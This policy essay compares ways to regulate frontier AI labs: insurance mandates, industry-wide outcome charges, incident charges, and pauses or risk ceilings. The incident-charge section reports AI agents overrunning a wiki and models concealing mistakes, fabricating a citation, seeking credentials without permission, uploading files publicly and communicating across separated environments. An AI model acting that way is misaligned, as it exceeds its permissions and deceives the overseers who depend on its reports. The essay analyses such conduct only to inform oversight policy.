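Compulsory insurance moves the hidden-effort problem from the authority to the insurer. If the insurer cannot observe care either, requiring full cover removes a firm's reason to take any. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility may skip extra inspections and staff training that would not change its premium, whereas without the policy it would have its own $200 million to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,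 again finds that an insurance requirement weakens incentives when insurers cannot observe care.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he reports that the company did not fund the research. He finds that insurers try harder when a few policies carry large sums and when they specialise in one industry. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. Competition can weaken insurers' efforts, because a rival can lure away a customer after another insurer has paid to make that customer safer.

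The nuclear industry is his main example. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly on the results. He also cites studies finding that insurance for frequent, small releases of pollution sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced it.

Trout therefore compares two ways to write an insurance mandate for AI.

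| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few labs at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Size of the policy | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a lab's own subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

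Under the broad mandate, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes, wait for data on small losses and spend little effort on each customer. The largest companies would insure themselves. The narrow mandate would create an insurer with one job and a few customers, which would avoid ruin mainly by understanding the danger. He expects insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the labs would have to form a mutual, or the government would have to force insurers into a joint pool.

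The narrow mandate looks better to me than the broad one on his evidence, but $2 billion is small beside the harm.

The policy's payout limit is 0.02 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe and under 1 percent of the value of a $300 billion lab. The policy would barely change what the lab stands to lose, so its benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that do not require a second login step.

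Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each lab's technology, and expects premiums to depend heavily on things they can easily verify, such as the scale of the lab's operations. Such a premium resembles a compute tax, because it charges a lab for its size but not for its carelessness. He also finds that insurers price known risks fairly well but have suffered ruinous losses from events they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

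An American fund for oil spills gets its main income from a fixed tax on each barrel. The fund ensures that money is available for victims, but a careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one. In his comparison, Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for encouraging care, and reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A compute tax that paid into a fund for victims of AI accidents would have the same flaw.

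### Charging every lab for the shared outcome

A regulator can measure the fertiliser in a river but not how much of it came from each farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985), later a 1988 journal article, Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every farm according to the pollution in the river as a whole. Each farm pays

t × (measured pollution − target) + k

where t is a rate per unit of pollution and k is a fixed penalty that applies only when pollution exceeds the target. When pollution is below the target, the first part becomes a credit. If each unit of pollution does the same harm, the right t for every farm is the full harm of a unit, and the authority can leave out k.

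The idea comes from the theory of teams. Karp notes that Segerson drew on Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which deals with people who produce something together when nobody can see who worked hard. If three partners split their earnings equally, each keeps a third of what their extra effort brings in, so each works too little. No rule that shares out exactly what the team earns can fix this. The solution is to change each partner's pay by the full value of what the team gains or loses, which requires an outsider to absorb the difference. Segerson points out that a government can do this because pollution charges need not add up to the damage.

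Suppose three labs can each do safety work that costs $12 billion and prevents $30 billion of expected harm. If the labs split the bill for harm equally, a lab that does the work spends $12 billion to save itself $10 billion, so none of them does it. Together they save $36 billion on safety work, but expected harm is $90 billion higher. If each lab instead pays for the whole industry's harm, the work saves it $30 billion, so it does the work whatever its rivals decide.

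This charge rewards safety effort that a compute tax misses. A month that a researcher spends trying to break a model lowers the charge as much as an experiment that prevents the same harm. The charge also gives labs a reason to share safety methods, because a method that makes a rival safer lowers every lab's bill. Like a charge on a single lab's assessed risk, it does not correct business stealing.

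One objection is that the labs could collude. Acting together, the three labs save $90 billion whenever they prevent $30 billion of harm, so they would be willing to spend far too much on safety. The public might forgive that, but it would be less forgiving if the labs agreed to hide evidence of danger, which would lower all their bills at once. The government could also pay out far more in credits than an improvement is worth because, as Segerson notes, each polluter receives credit for the entire improvement. A fixed penalty without credits avoids that cost.

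A lab could also opt out of the charge by moving its research to a country without one, taking the danger with it. Segerson observes that farmers facing such a charge can opt out only by quitting farming.

Small labs would have the strongest reason to complain. If a large lab's carelessness adds $30 billion to the industry's expected harm, a small rival worth $5 billion is charged the same $30 billion, which bankrupts it without making it any more careful. The authority could exempt small labs without weakening the incentive for the others, because each of the others would still pay for the whole industry's harm. But the exempt labs would then have only their own private reasons to take care.

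The hardest objection to charging for outcomes is that a catastrophe happens once. A regulator can sample a river every month, and farmers can adjust after each bill. An AI catastrophe gives only one reading, and may leave nobody to collect the payment. To persuade a lab to do safety work, a fixed penalty must be at least the cost of the work divided by the resulting fall in the probability of paying. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, work that prevents $30 billion of expected harm lowers its probability by 0.3 percentage points. If that work costs each lab $12 billion, the penalty would have to be at least $4 trillion per lab.

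The authority would therefore need an outcome that changes before any catastrophe. It could charge every lab according to outside assessors' estimate of the industry's total risk. Nobody would have to divide that risk between labs, but every lab would want the estimate to be low, so none would gain by revealing that another was dangerous.

### Charging for incidents

The number of times AI systems misbehave is another measure that changes before a catastrophe. A charge on reported incidents is easy to administer, but it gives developers a reason not to report them.

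Events in September 2026 show how much outsiders rely on labs to disclose incidents. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode does not fit neatly into either category. In Fortune (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these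 events either.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months and published a voluntary framework for reporting others. Scripps News reports that OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought credentials without permission, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be separate. Under a charge per reported incident, OpenAI would have paid for all six, while a lab that did not report the same incidents would have paid nothing. Unless somebody graded the incidents, the charge would also have been the same for fabricating a citation as for seeking credentials.

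Fining concealment helps, but how much depends on the size of the fine and which incidents it covers. Suppose a lab is charged $100 million for each incident it reports, and outsiders discover one in five of those it does not report. Hiding an incident saves the lab money unless the penalty on discovery is at least $500 million. A lab can also reduce its charges by monitoring poorly and so finding fewer incidents to report. Suppose ten incidents occur in a year, and good monitoring would catch eight while poor monitoring would catch two. If the penalty applies only to deliberate concealment, good monitoring costs the lab $600 million more in charges. If a $500 million penalty applies to every incident that outsiders find first, the lab expects to pay $1 billion with either kind of monitoring, so only a larger penalty gives it a financial reason to monitor better.

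A simpler rule would charge labs nothing for incidents they report promptly and a large amount for incidents outsiders find first. The authority would lose a way to charge for danger, but it would learn more, and the reports could help it decide which labs to audit.

### Limits on conduct

A regulator could restrict what labs do with their compute instead of charging them for danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six such rules, based mainly on the AI Futures Project's proposals, and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each.

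| Rule | What the lab must do | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares of compute to customers and to safety research | How the lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Pause, all compute to customers | Stop capability and safety research | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Stop dedicated capability research and move its compute to safety | That capability research has stopped and safety compute does safety research |
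| Lag on research models | Use only older models for capability research | Which model the research uses |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety, leaving capability research alone | How the lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever monthly risk reaches a cap, and move the freed compute to safety | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

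The AI Futures Project gives as examples floors of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, a nine-month lag, and a ceiling of 1 percent per company per month.

A pause is easiest to check if all compute must go to customers, because the regulator can compare the lab's compute with its customers' bills, as it would under a tax on R&D compute. But this kind of pause also stops safety research that needs dedicated compute. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if research compute moves to safety and development then follows its original path a year late. His equations imply a risk of about 57 percent if the compute goes to customers instead. A regulator that could verify safety compute could therefore cut the risk by about 42 percentage points more in this scenario.

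Enforcing the pause that allows safety research takes much better evidence than collecting a tax. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. A lab that normally spends 50 percent of its compute on capability, and hides 6 percent during the pause, would still advance at about 35 percent of its usual speed. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could reduce the error to that 6 percent, and a tax on capability compute could still work despite an error of that size.

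Some rules can also increase the risk. If safety research produces nothing, going slower only prolongs how long labs run dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, compute floors then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models raises it by 16.8. An early 12-month pause lowers it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's assumption that each step is no more dangerous when the lab moves twice as fast. If haste causes mistakes, catching up after a pause could cancel the gain.

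The timing of a pause matters even when safety research works. In the main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what labs learn early stops being useful by the end, the best time to pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the risk to 27 percent instead of 30, but gives up some protection in the meantime.

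Floors, pauses and lags fix when each level of capability arrives, so the risk depends on how much safety research achieves by then. A ceiling fixes the risk, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A tax fixes only the price of going faster, so both the dates and the risk remain uncertain.

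### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

Gan asks when a government that fears a foreign rival can promise to limit both risk and delay. His ceiling allows a hazard of 0.0492 a month across three labs, which is about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. Under his deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, the time he assumes a rival would need to catch up.

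Without any safety knowledge, the final model would exceed the danger ceiling about 57 times over, so labs have to halve the danger almost six times. If they put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the total is at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months of full-speed development plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

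Gan then constructs a policy that does keep them. For the first year, labs put all their compute into safety research. Their compute quadruples in that year, so they can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent and keep the other 87.5 percent on safety. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

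The five-year figure does not show when the loss occurs. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the value over the first two years. Labs would also have to survive those months without paying customers, which the model leaves out. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, labs would need to spend only 7.5 months on safety alone. The five-year loss would then fall to 4.1 percent, with the risk again at 8 percent, but customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

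These numbers are illustrative, like those in Gan's other papers. The policy relies on early safety knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful along the way, the policy would fail even at the assumed productivity. The monthly cap on the hazard gives little protection by itself, since 30 months at the cap would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk under the policy is 8 percent because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of that time.

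Gan assumes that labs follow the rule. To enforce it, a regulator would need to confirm that every lab spent a year on nothing but safety research, then kept seven eighths of its compute on that research while building the most valuable models in its history. A lab that disguised capability work as safety work during the first year would violate the pause and invalidate the calculation behind the guarantee.
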